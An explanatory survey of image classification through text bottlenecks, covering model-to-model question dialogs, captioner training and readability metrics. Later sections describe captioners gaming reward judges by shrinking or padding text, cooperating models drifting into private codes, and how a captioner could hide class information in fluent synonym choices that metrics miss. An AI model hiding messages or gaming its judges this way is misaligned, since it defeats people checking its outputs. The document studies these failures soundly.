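Asking the same question again helps if the errors are independent. If each answer is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority of three would be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But repetition adds nothing if the network always gives the same answer, and a network that samples its answers can repeat the same mistake. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a couple side by side. When asked to confirm that the woman was behind the man, the answerer agreed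 in four out of five samples. The useful evidence, that the two were walking arm in arm, came from a different question.

An answerer that outputs "can't tell" is much better than one that guesses wrongly. If 10 percent of the answers were "can't tell" and the rest were correct, each answer could carry 0.9 bits. Ten answers could then carry 9 bits, which is enough in principle to distinguish 100 classes. Two of the medical datasets in the 2023 study of information pursuit include "can't say" as a possible answer, but the bird attributes allow only yes or no.

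Short answers can hold more than yes or no. If a question about colour has eight equally likely answers, a correct answer gives up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Suppose again that 10 percent of answers are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other seven colours. The limit falls to

3 − 0.47 − 0.1 × log₂ 7 ≈ 2.25 bits,

so three answers could carry slightly more than the 6.6 bits needed for 100 classes. Real questions fall well short of this. Most animals come in a few colours, many classes share a colour, and an answerer may use "brown" and "tan" for the same coat. Open questions are still attractive when a person has to read the dialog, because one answer can replace several rounds of yes or no.

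### Question lists written by a language model

A fixed list of questions limits what the system can find out. If none of them separates two species, asking them in a different order won't help. Writing a good list by hand is hard when there are many classes, so Chan and colleagues had GPT-3, a large language model, list the visual attributes of each class. They used CLIP to answer the questions. Its answer to "blue color" is a similarity score between the phrase and the image, so the method is closer to a concept bottleneck model that selects its concepts one at a time than to a dialog in words.

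For the birds, GPT-3's 518 attributes gave about 7 percent better accuracy after 96 questions than the 312 human-written ones. CLIP answered the questions in both cases. The table compares the method with Label-free CBM, a concept bottleneck model that uses a language model's list after filtering out unsuitable concepts.

| Dataset | Classes | Questions | Accuracy | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
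| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 10 | 5 | 86.84% | – |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 10 | 30 | 94.11% | 86.40% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 45 | 67.11% | 71.95% |
| Birds | 200 | 50 | about 65% | 74.31% |

The method did better on CIFAR-10's ten broad classes and worse on finer distinctions. Part of its advantage on CIFAR-10 may come from the final classifier, which is a neural network rather than a weighted sum. Chan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to CLIP's noisy answers. The earlier bird experiment supports this, because a network trained on the bird attributes reached 76.73 percent with far fewer questions, even though it used the list that did worse here. For these birds, the quality of the answers seems to matter more than the choice of questions.

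A single bad answer can change the prediction. In one example from CIFAR-10, CLIP gave a photograph of an airplane a positive score for "a nest", and the system predicted "ship". When Chan and colleagues changed only that score to −1, the prediction became "airplane". It isn't obvious, though, why a nest should help distinguish ships from airplanes.

The system can also learn the list of questions. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023) describes training that alternates between updating the questions and improving the questioner and classifier.

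### Language models that ask as they go

A language model can also write each question during the dialog. In *ChatGPT Asks, BLIP-2 Answers* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT writes questions about an image it can't see, BLIP-2 answers them, and the system turns the answers into a longer description. These descriptions identified 53 percent more objects than those from BLIP-2 alone. That is promising for a task like COCO's, where the labels are objects, but Zhu and colleagues evaluated the descriptions, not a classifier. *Clarification as Supervision* (2025) applies a similar arrangement to questions about images. A vision-language model is first instructed to describe whatever might be relevant to the question without answering it, and a text-only model can then request missing details.

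The information calculation is harder when the system can ask any question, because there is no fixed list to search and the system needs reliable class probabilities after every possible answer. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) measures uncertainty by the size of a prediction set, a set of candidates large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. A question is useful if it is expected to shrink this set. The method works with questions from a fixed list or from a language model, but its experiments cover the game Twenty Questions and medical dialogs, not images.

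Nguyen and colleagues recently tested how well language models question an unreliable answerer. A text-only model has to answer a multiple-choice question about an image by questioning a vision-language model. For each query, the system samples five replies and passes on one, along with the number that agree with it. The benchmark has 1,000 problems. The researchers kept only problems where the answerer, asked directly, was right in one to five of 11 attempts, and where at least one person could find the solution from its replies.

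On everyday photographs, one answerer (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) was right 20.3 percent of the time when asked directly. The best language model reached 53.6 percent by questioning it, and people using the same text-only channel reached 70 percent. These numbers exaggerate the usual benefit of a dialog because the researchers chose problems that the answerer finds difficult. They also required that a person could solve each problem, which favours people in the comparison. Still, people did much better than any of the models with the same unreliable answerer, so the models were asking poor questions, misreading the replies, or both.

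Differences in questioning help explain the gap. People opened by asking for a broad description 97 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the strongest model examined and 38 percent for a smaller one. In later rounds, 23 percent of the smaller model's questions only sought to confirm an existing belief, compared with 13 percent of people's. In 46 percent of its dialogs on everyday photographs, the smaller model was over 70 percent confident after a single reply. Its confidence was higher on average when it was wrong (0.93) than when it was right (0.89), so information pursuit with probabilities like these would stop too soon.

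### What a question can give away

A question can be evidence about an image before anyone answers it, as with the 2018 system's question about a stop sign. If a questioner with access to the image asks "What colour is the zebra?", the question already suggests that the image shows a zebra, and the answer "black and white" adds almost nothing.

The chain rule for mutual information separates the two contributions. Let Dₖ be the dialog after k rounds. For a dialog of K rounds,

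I(Y; D_K) = Σₖ [ I(Y; Qₖ | Dₖ₋₁) + I(Y; Aₖ | Dₖ₋₁, Qₖ) ].

The term with Qₖ measures the information added by the choice of question, and the term with Aₖ measures the information added by the answer. In information pursuit the question term is zero because the questioner has only the earlier answers. Its first question is the same for every image, and anyone with those answers could work out the next question without seeing the image. The question term is also zero for a language model that receives only text, even if it chooses questions partly at random. If the model receives a caption, its questions can depend on the caption, but they add no information about the image beyond what is in the caption and earlier answers.

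A questioner that can see the image has no such restriction. If trained on ten kinds of animal, it could ask "What colour is the zebra?" for every zebra, "Is the giraffe eating?" for every giraffe, and a different question for each other class. A text classifier could then be right every time even if the answerer replied "yes" to everything. The question would carry log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and the answer none. The 5.3-bit limit for ten noisy answers would not apply to the whole dialog, because the questions would also carry information about the image.

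One way to find out how much the 2018 system relies on its questions would be to keep them, replace the answers with random ones, and measure how far accuracy falls. Bucher and colleagues do not report such a test.

A questioner that can't see the image can find an object the caption omitted only by guessing. It may ask about a zebra that isn't there, and if the answerer replies "black and white" anyway, the text will contain false evidence.

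### What a dialog adds to a caption, and what it costs

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people first asked for what amounts to a caption, and only then asked about details. This suggests why a caption and a dialog together did better than either alone in the 2018 experiment.

The benefit of questioning depends on how much the answerer gets wrong or leaves out when it has to respond at once. Nguyen and colleagues ran a small pilot with a stronger answerer, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, on problems chosen for a weaker one. Questioning raised accuracy only from 49.1 to 50.4 percent on everyday photographs, and lowered it from 85.2 to 81.0 percent on one set of questions requiring cultural knowledge. But on charts, which were hard for this answerer, accuracy rose from 37.8 to 68.6 percent. With another Gemini model that already read the charts better, the gain was only 5.4 points. A dialog therefore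 seems most useful when the answerer can report details correctly but fails to combine them into the right conclusion.

Every extra answer also adds a chance of error. If each of ten answers is independently right 90 percent of the time, all ten are right in only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent of dialogs. A classifier can often still choose the correct class despite one wrong answer, but someone checking the text would find at least one false statement in about two dialogs out of three.

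Repetition wastes rounds that could have corrected such mistakes or covered something new. Information pursuit avoids repetition without a special rule, because a question whose answer is already in the dialog is expected to add no information. Near-duplicates add little too. Chan and colleagues give the example of asking whether a bird is small after asking whether it is tiny.

Dialogs also take time, because each question depends on the previous answer, so the rounds must run in sequence. A ten-round dialog between two large models requires at least ten calls to each, and sampling five replies per question means the answerer generates 50 replies. More samples may not help much, since increasing the number from five to 11 left accuracy about the same in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Stopping once the class is nearly certain saves more, since an easy image may need only a few questions.

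## How can the text be trained for the task and stay readable?

A captioner trained only on people's captions may leave out details that distinguish the classes. Training it on the text classifier's errors could correct this, but gradients can't pass through the choice of a word. Bucher and colleagues faced the same obstacle with their questioner. Researchers have found ways to train captioners despite this, but the text often becomes unreadable.

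### Three ways around the choice of a word

The simplest way is to avoid choosing a word during training. A text classifier represents each word as a vector called an embedding. If the captioner gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.4, it can pass on an average of their embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, instead of E(dog) alone:

0.6 · E(dog) + 0.4 · E(cat)

A small change in the probabilities slightly changes the average and therefore the error, so gradients can flow. However, the classifier trains on blends that match no real word, then must handle real words at test time.

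Gumbel-softmax sampling can bring the blend closer to a single word. Let p be the captioner's probabilities for the next word. The weights in the blend are

e = softmax( (log p + g) / τ ),

where g holds one random number per word, drawn from the Gumbel distribution. With this distribution, log p + g is largest for "dog" exactly 60 percent of the time and for "cat" 40 percent, so picking the largest value is the same as sampling a word. Softmax replaces this pick with positive weights that add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how evenly it spreads them.

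Suppose the random numbers are 0.1 for "dog" and 1.2 for "cat". The sums are −0.41 and 0.28, so "cat" is chosen. Its weight is 67 percent at temperature τ = 1, 99.9 percent at τ = 0.1 and only 52 percent at τ = 10. A lower temperature brings the output closer to a single word but makes the gradients less reliable, so training commonly starts at a high temperature, which is then lowered.

Reinforcement learning uses real words throughout. The captioner samples a complete caption y for an image x, and the system gives the caption a reward R. The REINFORCE rule then moves the captioner's weights in the direction

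(R − b) · ∇ log G(y|x).

Here G(y|x) is the probability of the caption, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and b is a baseline, the reward expected without any improvement. Training makes a caption more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below.

The rule works because the average reward is Σ G(y|x) R(y), and only G depends on the captioner's weights. Since ∇G = G · ∇ log G, the gradient of the average reward equals the average of R · ∇ log G, which the system can estimate from samples. This doesn't require a derivative of R, so the reward can come from a separate model that reads the actual words. But each caption gets only one reward, so it takes many samples to find out which words helped.

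### Training on class labels alone

*Seeing in Words* (Saifullah, Wen and colleagues, 2023) used averaged embeddings to train a bottleneck for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It added soft prompts, which are trainable vectors that take the place of input words, to a BLIP model with fixed weights. For each soft prompt, BLIP outputs probabilities over its vocabulary, which the system converts into a blended embedding. The system then averages the embeddings across positions, and a linear layer predicts the class from the result. Training updates only the soft prompts and the linear layer, using class labels and no example captions. At test time the system takes the most likely word at each position, so the linear layer receives only words and the bottleneck is strict.

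The training raised accuracy by 24 points over BLIP's ordinary captions. Saifullah and colleagues also tried three ways to make the text more readable.

| Text | ImageNet accuracy | With added Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BLIP caption | 42.8% | 40.2% |
| Trained text | 67.1% | 64.8% |
| Trained text, diversity loss | 68.9% | 66.4% |
| Trained text, language-model loss | 64.0% | 62.2% |
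| Trained text, no repeated words | 62.1% | 59.9% |

For a photograph labelled "trombone", BLIP's caption describes children sitting in front of a bass. The trained text, "there musician trombone trombone trombone", names the right instrument but is no longer a sentence.

The classifier's design helps explain the repetition. Its linear layer receives an average, so each class score is the average of the words' separate contributions. Suppose that in telling trombones from cellos, "trombone" contributes 5 points, "brass" 3 and "a" 0. Then "a brass trombone" averages 2.7, while "trombone trombone trombone" averages 5. The average also discards word order, so putting the words in grammatical order can't improve the score.

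The diversity loss penalizes similarity between the words in a text. It raised accuracy by 1.8 points, perhaps because distinguishing one class from 999 others takes more than one kind of word. Saifullah and colleagues inspected the outputs themselves and judged that this version best balanced readability and usefulness. The language-model loss feeds the words back through BLIP's language model and penalizes improbable text. It lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

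The ban on repeated words applied only at test time and lowered performance by 5.1 points. It turned the trombone text into "there a music trombone trumpets chair brass trumpet", which is more varied but still not a sentence. The linear layer had been trained on text with repetitions, which may explain part of the drop.

Some of the trained text is also misleading. For a totem pole, the text is "there bird to to statue to to to pole". BLIP's vocabulary includes pieces of words, and "to" is probably the beginning of "totem". A reader would take it for a preposition, but the classifier can use it as evidence for a totem pole, which is a small case of leakage. For a rifle, the text is "rifle" repeated, with one "gun", which is easy to understand but adds nothing beyond the label.

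### A penalty for departing from ordinary captions

Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024), in *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, trained the whole system together, including the image encoder, the captioner and the classifier. They used Gumbel-softmax during training and real words at test time. To keep the text readable, they added a penalty to the classification loss:

L = L_class + λ · R

R measures how much the captioner differs from a frozen copy of itself made before training. The number λ, usually 0.1, is the weight on R.

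Let q(e|x) be the probability that the frozen captioner gives to text e for image x, and p(e|x) the probability from the captioner in training. Yamaguchi and Nishida start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

R = Σₑ q(e|x) log [ q(e|x) / p(e|x) ]
 = Σₑ q(e|x) log q(e|x) − Σₑ q(e|x) log p(e|x)

The first sum depends only on the frozen captioner, so training can't change it and can ignore it. The second covers every possible text, which is far too many to compute. Yamaguchi and Nishida therefore replace it with a single text e*, which the frozen captioner generates by beam search, a method that compares several promising sentences to find a likely one. The penalty becomes

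R ≈ −log p(e*|x) = −Σₗ log p(e*ₗ | x, e*₁ … e*ₗ₋₁).

This is ordinary caption training with the frozen captioner's sentence as the target. Suppose the sentence has 15 words and the new captioner gives each a probability of 0.9. The penalty is 15 × 0.105 ≈ 1.6. If one word falls to 0.01 because the captioner now gives another word a higher probability, the penalty rises to about 6.1. If all 15 fall to 0.01, it rises to about 69. Changing one word therefore adds a much smaller penalty than replacing the whole sentence.

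The approximation changes the goal slightly. The exact penalty is zero when the new captioner produces the same texts as the old one with the same probabilities, whereas the approximate penalty is lowest when the new captioner always produces e*. Yamaguchi and Nishida accept this because they want readable explanations rather than a perfect copy of the old captioner.

They compared versions with and without the penalty on several datasets. In the table, CLIP-Score measures how well the text matches the image, and perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to the language model GPT-2. Lower perplexity is meant to indicate more fluent text.

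| System | Aircraft accuracy | Bird accuracy | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet CLIP-Score | ImageNet perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, no text | 77.9% | 83.5% | 65.2% | – | – |
| Frozen captioner | 45.2% | 68.0% | 56.0% | 0.77 | 200 |
| Trained, no penalty | 70.8% | 61.9% | 66.6% | 0.50 | 517 |
| Trained, with penalty | 74.1% | 81.0% | 67.8% | 0.79 | 123 |

Without the penalty, the text degenerated into repetition. The text for a photograph of a lynx was "when when when when", and for a flycatcher it was a string of 2s. Yet ImageNet accuracy was only 1.2 points lower than with the penalty.

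This was possible because the classifier in these experiments also received the image features, so it could classify a lynx without the text. The result therefore doesn't show that nonsense text alone is enough to classify images. Accuracy with BLIP fell sharply when Yamaguchi and Nishida gave the classifier only text. The text mattered more for the birds, where collapse lowered accuracy by 19 points, to below that of the system with the frozen captioner.

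The side path may also explain why this collapse looks different from the one in *Seeing in Words*. There, the text was the classifier's only source of information, so it had to indicate the class, and the repeated words were informative. Here the text didn't have to indicate the class. The nonsense may still have encoded it, for example with a different repeated word for each class. The two published examples can't show whether it did, because they come from different datasets and therefore different models.

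With the penalty, the captions changed in small and sometimes useful ways. The frozen captioner described the flycatcher as "a bird perched on a wire fence", and the trained one described it as "a small green and yellow bird" in the same place. The lynx changed from a "cat" to a "furry feline", which adds almost no detail.

Even a weak penalty prevented collapse. On a dataset of car models, raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 0.01 increased CLIP-Score from 0.48 to 0.72 and accuracy from 86.6 to 89.2 percent. Accuracy peaked at 89.5 percent with λ = 0.1 and fell to 87.6 percent at λ = 1, while perplexity kept improving. The smaller differences in accuracy call for some caution, because the reported accuracy of the default settings varies between comparisons on the same dataset (88.65, 89.47 and 90.48 percent).

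### Why cooperating models drift away from English

A captioner and a classifier that learn together are like two agents that cooperate by sending messages. If they are trained only to succeed at the task, the messages can take any form that the second agent can learn to use. Kottur and colleagues (2017) studied languages that emerge when agents interact. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) studied agents that already know English.

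Lee and colleagues used one model to translate French into English and a second to translate that English into German. They then trained the two together on French sentences with correct German translations. They trained the first model through REINFORCE, with a reward that depended on the probability the second model assigned to the correct German. Neither model received the correct English during this stage, but the researchers had it and could measure how far the English messages drifted. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a correct one.

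| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second model learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, language-model reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both learn, language-model and image rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Joint training raised the German score by 8.2 points but lowered the English score by 14.8, more than half its value. Training only the second model raised the German score by 6.1 points without any drift in the English, so letting the English drift added only 2.1 points.

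The language-model reward favours probable English, which keeps messages grammatical but doesn't preserve their meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of the message "2 elephants and 1 lion". Without constraints, the agents might replace it with "floopy globber". With a language-model reward, they might use "democracy is a political system", which is good English but could equally serve as a code. The image reward therefore checks whether the message matches a photograph of the scene.

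Both constraints improved the German as well as the English, and the penalty for departing from ordinary captions likewise improved classification, so readability and accuracy don't always conflict. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints help by narrowing the range of languages the models have to search.

Training did not directly reward the first model for ending a message, and the model also tended to repeat the same token, so the researchers capped the message length. *Seeing in Words* produced similar strings with a different training method and kind of reader, which suggests that the objective matters more than how gradients are passed through words.

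Another option is to choose among the language model's outputs without changing their wording. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, sampled from a language model trained on general text and reranked the samples for the task. In a game where one player's message has to identify an image, this worked better than the alternatives with a human partner. For a classifier, the equivalent would be to generate several ordinary captions and keep the most useful one. This can't help if none of the captions mentions the detail needed to classify the image.

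### Rewarding captions that a fixed reader can use

A private code only works if the model reading it learns the code. The second model in the translation experiment was also learning, and so were the text classifiers in the image systems. If the reader is instead a fixed model already trained on English, the captioner has to use words in roughly their usual sense.

*CAPWAP* (Fisch, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained a captioner in this way, though for answering questions rather than classification. Its example is a photograph of a bus. The caption "There is a green bus" is true, but doesn't help someone who asks where the bus is going. A more useful caption mentions that people are boarding the number 14 to Bembridge. The captioner doesn't receive the question, so it has to learn what people usually ask.

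The reader is a model that finds an answer within a passage or indicates that there is none. It receives the question and the caption. The reward is the F1 score of its answer, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The baseline b in the REINFORCE rule is the reward for the captioner's current most likely caption.

Most early captions don't help the reader answer any questions, so they earn no reward and the captioner has little to learn from. Fisch and colleagues therefore built a second model that writes a caption from a known question and answer. Given "What is the ferry boat doing?" and "Lowering its ramp", it might write "A ferry boat is lowering its ramp". They kept the captions from which the reader could recover the answer and trained the captioner on them before reinforcement learning.

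The table gives F1 scores for questions about new images. The generic captioner has the same design but trained only on COCO captions.

| Source of questions | Generic captioner | Question reward | Question reward after synthetic captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 25.2 | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| GQA, compositional questions | 11.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Visual7W, longer answers | 13.2 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| VizWiz, visually impaired users | 12.6 | 28.5 | 27.8 |

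The trained captions were more useful than the COCO captions, which people wrote for no particular purpose and which scored only 25.7 on the VQA questions. The largest gain was on VizWiz, where the questions come from people who needed the answers and often concern details such as what is on a food package.

The captions became more useful but less fluent. Human raters judged the captions from the last column less fluent than generic ones in 63 to 70 percent of comparisons, depending on the dataset. On the VQA images, they also judged them less accurate in 67 percent of comparisons. Reinforcement learning without the synthetic examples generally produced worse captions. On GQA, raters found the captions from the version with synthetic examples more fluent in 84 percent of comparisons, and those from the version without them more fluent in 6 percent.

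A fixed reader therefore preserves a caption's meaning better than its grammar. The reader could probably answer "Which instrument is it?" from "trombone trombone trombone". But using a reader is still better than checking for the right words. When Fisch and colleagues rewarded any caption that contained the answer, VizWiz captions contained it more often (39.0 percent of the time, up from 34.3), but the reader gave the exact answer less often (13.5 percent, down from 22.0).

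*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A text-only language model answers multiple-choice questions from the caption, and the reward is the share it gets right. A bigger model wrote the questions. The researchers kept only those that a vision-language model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, so that general knowledge or clues in the wording would not be enough to answer them. They also shuffled the options each time, because language models can favour particular positions.

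The training method, GRPO, samples a group of captions for each image and compares their rewards. Suppose four captions earn 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. Subtracting the mean (0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.18) gives relative scores of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last caption more likely and the first less likely. A Kullback–Leibler penalty stabilizes training.

Xing and colleagues compared this with rewards from models that rated caption quality directly. The scores are averages over question-answering benchmarks in which the answering model receives only the caption.

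| Captioner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no extra training | 39.9 |
| Trained with UnifiedReward as judge | 38.4 |
| Trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 |
| Trained with question reward (CapRL) | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, no extra training | 48.3 |

The small captioner matched one with 24 times as many parameters. Gains were largest on charts and infographics, where a caption can report many exact figures. The test closely resembles the training, though, and its answering model is a fine-tuned version of the one that supplied the rewards. More independent evidence comes from training other vision-language models on the captions. When Xing and colleagues recaptioned the images in two existing datasets, the average score over 12 benchmarks rose from 56.7 to 58.7 for one dataset and from 57.1 to 59.9 for the other.

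The judges, which were meant to measure caption quality, caused their own kinds of text collapse. UnifiedReward scored short captions higher, and the captioner's output eventually shrank to ":description". The Qwen judge scored long captions higher, and the captioner padded its text with material irrelevant to the image.

A question reward can encourage padding too, since a longer text has more chances to contain an answer. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video and adds a length reward, which stays at its maximum up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072. This prevents extremely long texts, but 2,048 tokens is about three pages, far more than most people would read to check one classification.

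*Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of training to classification. Its system, LangCBM, has a vision-language model describe visual concepts in words, and a small pipeline then extracts the concepts and predicts the class. The model first learns to imitate example outputs (supervised fine-tuning), with reinforcement learning as an optional second stage. The paper claims concept and class accuracy competitive with other concept bottleneck models, and high accuracy after a person corrects the concepts. The examples give the text a standard to meet besides being useful for classification, but someone has to supply them.

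The opposite approach is to freeze the captioner and train only the classifier. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) do this and adapt the text through the prompt. A language model writes a checklist of attributes suited to the dataset, such as colour, texture and parts, and a frozen vision-language model follows it to describe each image. Their system then replaces class names and broader category names with phrases like "the object", which would remove most of a caption like "trombone trombone trombone".

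The classifier's errors never reach the captioner, so the two can't develop a code together. Cagliyan and colleagues' term for the design, "leakage-free", is too strong, because a frozen captioner may still recognise a species and list its typical attributes whether or not they are visible. The captioner also can't learn from the classifier's mistakes to mention something else.

### Do fluency and similarity scores measure readability?

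Yamaguchi and Nishida used CLIP-Score and perplexity to assess readability without asking human readers. CLIP-Score is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text. For a text of L tokens, perplexity is

exp( −(1/L) Σₗ log P(wₗ | w₁ … wₗ₋₁) ),

where P is the probability that GPT-2 gives to each token after the earlier ones. If every token has a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. The results for birds include human-written descriptions and random tokens, which help to show what the scores mean.

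| Text about birds | CLIP-Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.45 | 4,631 |
| BLIP, trained without penalty | 0.51 | 431 |
| BLIP, frozen | 0.75 | 174 |
| BLIP, trained with penalty | 0.79 | 167 |
| LLaVA with Mistral, trained with penalty | 0.81 | 17 |
| Human descriptions | 0.82 | 105 |

Both scores detect severe collapse, but perplexity is otherwise a poor guide to readability. The text from LLaVA, a larger vision-language model, has about a sixth of the perplexity of human descriptions, but it is probably not six times as readable. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, so generic phrases can score better than specific details that help a reader.

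A text can also do well on one score and badly on the other. Yamaguchi and Nishida tried penalizing changes to the model's weights instead of changes to its output. On the cars, the resulting text had a perplexity of 159, slightly better than the frozen captioner's 169, but its CLIP-Score was 0.51, almost as low as the collapsed text's. The captions were apparently fairly fluent but had little to do with the image, like the sentence about democracy.

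A high CLIP-Score doesn't guarantee readability either. CLIP Interrogator, which Udo and Koshinaka used on disaster photographs, selects phrases by how well CLIP matches them to the image, but the resulting text is hard to read.

Using both scores would catch many of these failures, but not a code hidden in good English. Suppose a captioner can choose between two near-synonyms, such as "cat" and "feline" or "small" and "little", at ten places in a description. Each choice can carry one bit, and ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 classes. The description could be fluent and match the image, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the choice of synonyms encoded the class.

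## How accurate is classification from text alone?

A strict bottleneck loses some accuracy if the text omits something the classifier needs. Researchers first measured this loss in few-shot learning, where a system must recognise a new category from a handful of examples.

### Learning a category from a few pictures

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, used artificial pictures of coloured shapes. Their system received four pictures that fitted the same concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and had to decide whether a fifth fitted it too. One network proposed descriptions of the concept, and the system kept the description w that best matched the four examples. It then compared this description with the fifth picture x:

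f(x; w) = σ( encode(w) · rep(x) )

Here encode(w) is a vector for the description, rep(x) is a vector for the picture, and σ turns their dot product into a probability. The picture vectors came from a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet, followed by two newly trained layers. Because the fifth picture enters as numbers, a person can read the rule the system applies but not what it detected in the picture, so the bottleneck is not strict.

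The system was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a similar network without language and 50 percent for guessing. With the true description it was right 78 percent of the time, so wrong descriptions account for about 8 points of the error. The other 22 points arose because the network often misjudged whether a picture matched a correct description.

The gain over 64 percent could come from classifying through a description or only from training on descriptions. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, separated the two by training an image network to predict descriptions as well as classes, then discarding the language part before testing. This network scored 67.3 percent on the shapes, compared with 66.6 for Andreas and colleagues' method, which still uses descriptions at test time, and 60.6 for a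 network trained without language. The difference between the two language methods is within the margin of error, so using descriptions at test time added no measurable accuracy.

Andreas and colleagues had also tried language as a training aid, but it did not improve results on the test set. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the design, which used one network for the example pictures and another for the new picture, with only one of the networks learning from language.

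The bottleneck did worse on real photographs. In each task, the system was given one labelled photograph of each of five bird species absent from training, and had to identify which of the five a new photograph showed. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. *Improving Few-Shot Image Classification Using Machine- and User-Generated Natural Language Descriptions* (Nishida, Nishida and Nishioka, 2022) later used the same task and added a version that combined text with image features.

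| What the classifier uses | Mu and colleagues | Nishida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image features, no language in training | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| Image features, language as training aid | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| Generated descriptions | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Generated descriptions and image features | – | 67.5% |

The third row covers two different designs. Mu and colleagues replaced only the labelled photographs with descriptions, as in the shapes task. Nishida and colleagues apparently converted the new photograph to text as well. That is close to a strict bottleneck, but not quite one, because the system weighted each word by the probability the captioner had given it. These weights helped the classifier discount doubtful words, but a person reading the description wouldn't see them.

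Both studies found that text alone was less accurate than image features alone, by 4.0 and 12.6 points. But both captioners were weak. Mu and colleagues trained theirs on 20 descriptions per species, and some of its output was factually wrong. More descriptions made the bottleneck more accurate, but it needed far more just to approach the accuracy of the network without language. Nishida and colleagues trained their captioner only on bird photographs, and its sentences were formulaic. For a bird with a red face, it mentioned brown wings and a white belly but not the face.

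Nishida and colleagues also tested how much the quality of the text mattered when the classifier had image features too. Descriptions taken at random from other photographs lowered accuracy to 58.9 percent, below the image-only result. To imitate a user correcting the machine's text, the researchers then used the human description of each photograph that was most similar to the generated one, which raised accuracy to 73.1 percent. A better captioner would presumably have achieved part of this gain.

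### Disaster photographs

Captioners improved greatly once they could learn from large collections of images and text. Udo and Koshinaka measured the effect by changing only the captioner. They froze each captioner and fine-tuned BERT, a language model widely used to classify text, on the captions. The image classifiers were also pretrained networks, which they fine-tuned on the same photographs. One task was to choose among seven disaster types, and the other was to choose among three levels of damage. Each accuracy is an average of five runs.

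| Input to the classifier | Disaster type | Damage severity |
|---|---|---|
| Text from InceptionV3+RNN | 42.4% | 55.1% |
| Text from BLIP | 70.6% | 72.5% |
| Text from BLIP-2 | 78.1% | 76.8% |
| Text from CLIP Interrogator | 85.1% | 79.9% |
| Image, ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Image, ResNet-101 | 79.7% | 77.4% |
| Image, ViT-Base | 84.2% | 79.0% |
| Image, ViT-Large | 82.0% | 77.6% |

Most captions from InceptionV3+RNN, a small captioner trained on COCO, had little to do with the disaster photographs. Replacing it with BLIP-2 and keeping the same text classifier raised the score for disaster type by almost 36 points. With BLIP-2's captions, which are ordinary sentences, the text classifier scored close to the ResNet image classifiers but 6 points below ViT-Base, the best image classifier.

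Only the text from CLIP Interrogator, which isn't meant for human readers, did better than ViT-Base. The phrases it adds to a BLIP caption account for most or all of the 14.5-point gain over BLIP alone. In an example from *Image Captioners Sometimes Tell More Than Images They See* (Udo and Koshinaka, 2023), the phrases for a photograph of earthquake damage included "earthquake" and "collapsed building". When a phrase names the class, CLIP has in effect already classified the photograph.

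On disaster type, the text classifier gets only about 28 more of the 3,213 test photographs right than ViT-Base does. Its lead was 8.8 points in the 2023 experiments, which used the same data and much the same text, because the best image classifier there was an EfficientNet at 76.5 percent. Within a year, a better image classifier had removed nine-tenths of that lead.

The comparison still favours the text because CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, while ViT-Base learned from a version of ImageNet. Some of the text's advantage may therefore come from CLIP's training rather than from putting the image into words. A classifier trained directly on CLIP's image features would help settle this, but Udo and Koshinaka didn't include one.

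Averaging the probabilities of the image and text classifiers, with a suitable weight, raised accuracy further with BLIP-2 or CLIP Interrogator. Udo and Koshinaka show this gain only as a curve, without numbers. In 2023 they found that the old captioner added almost nothing, and that BLIP helped a weak image classifier more than a stronger one. They conclude that captioners and image classifiers extract different features. That is plausible, but averaging two classifiers often helps even when both receive images, so the experiment needed a control that averaged two image classifiers, such as ViT-Base and a ResNet.

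### ImageNet, birds, cars and aircraft

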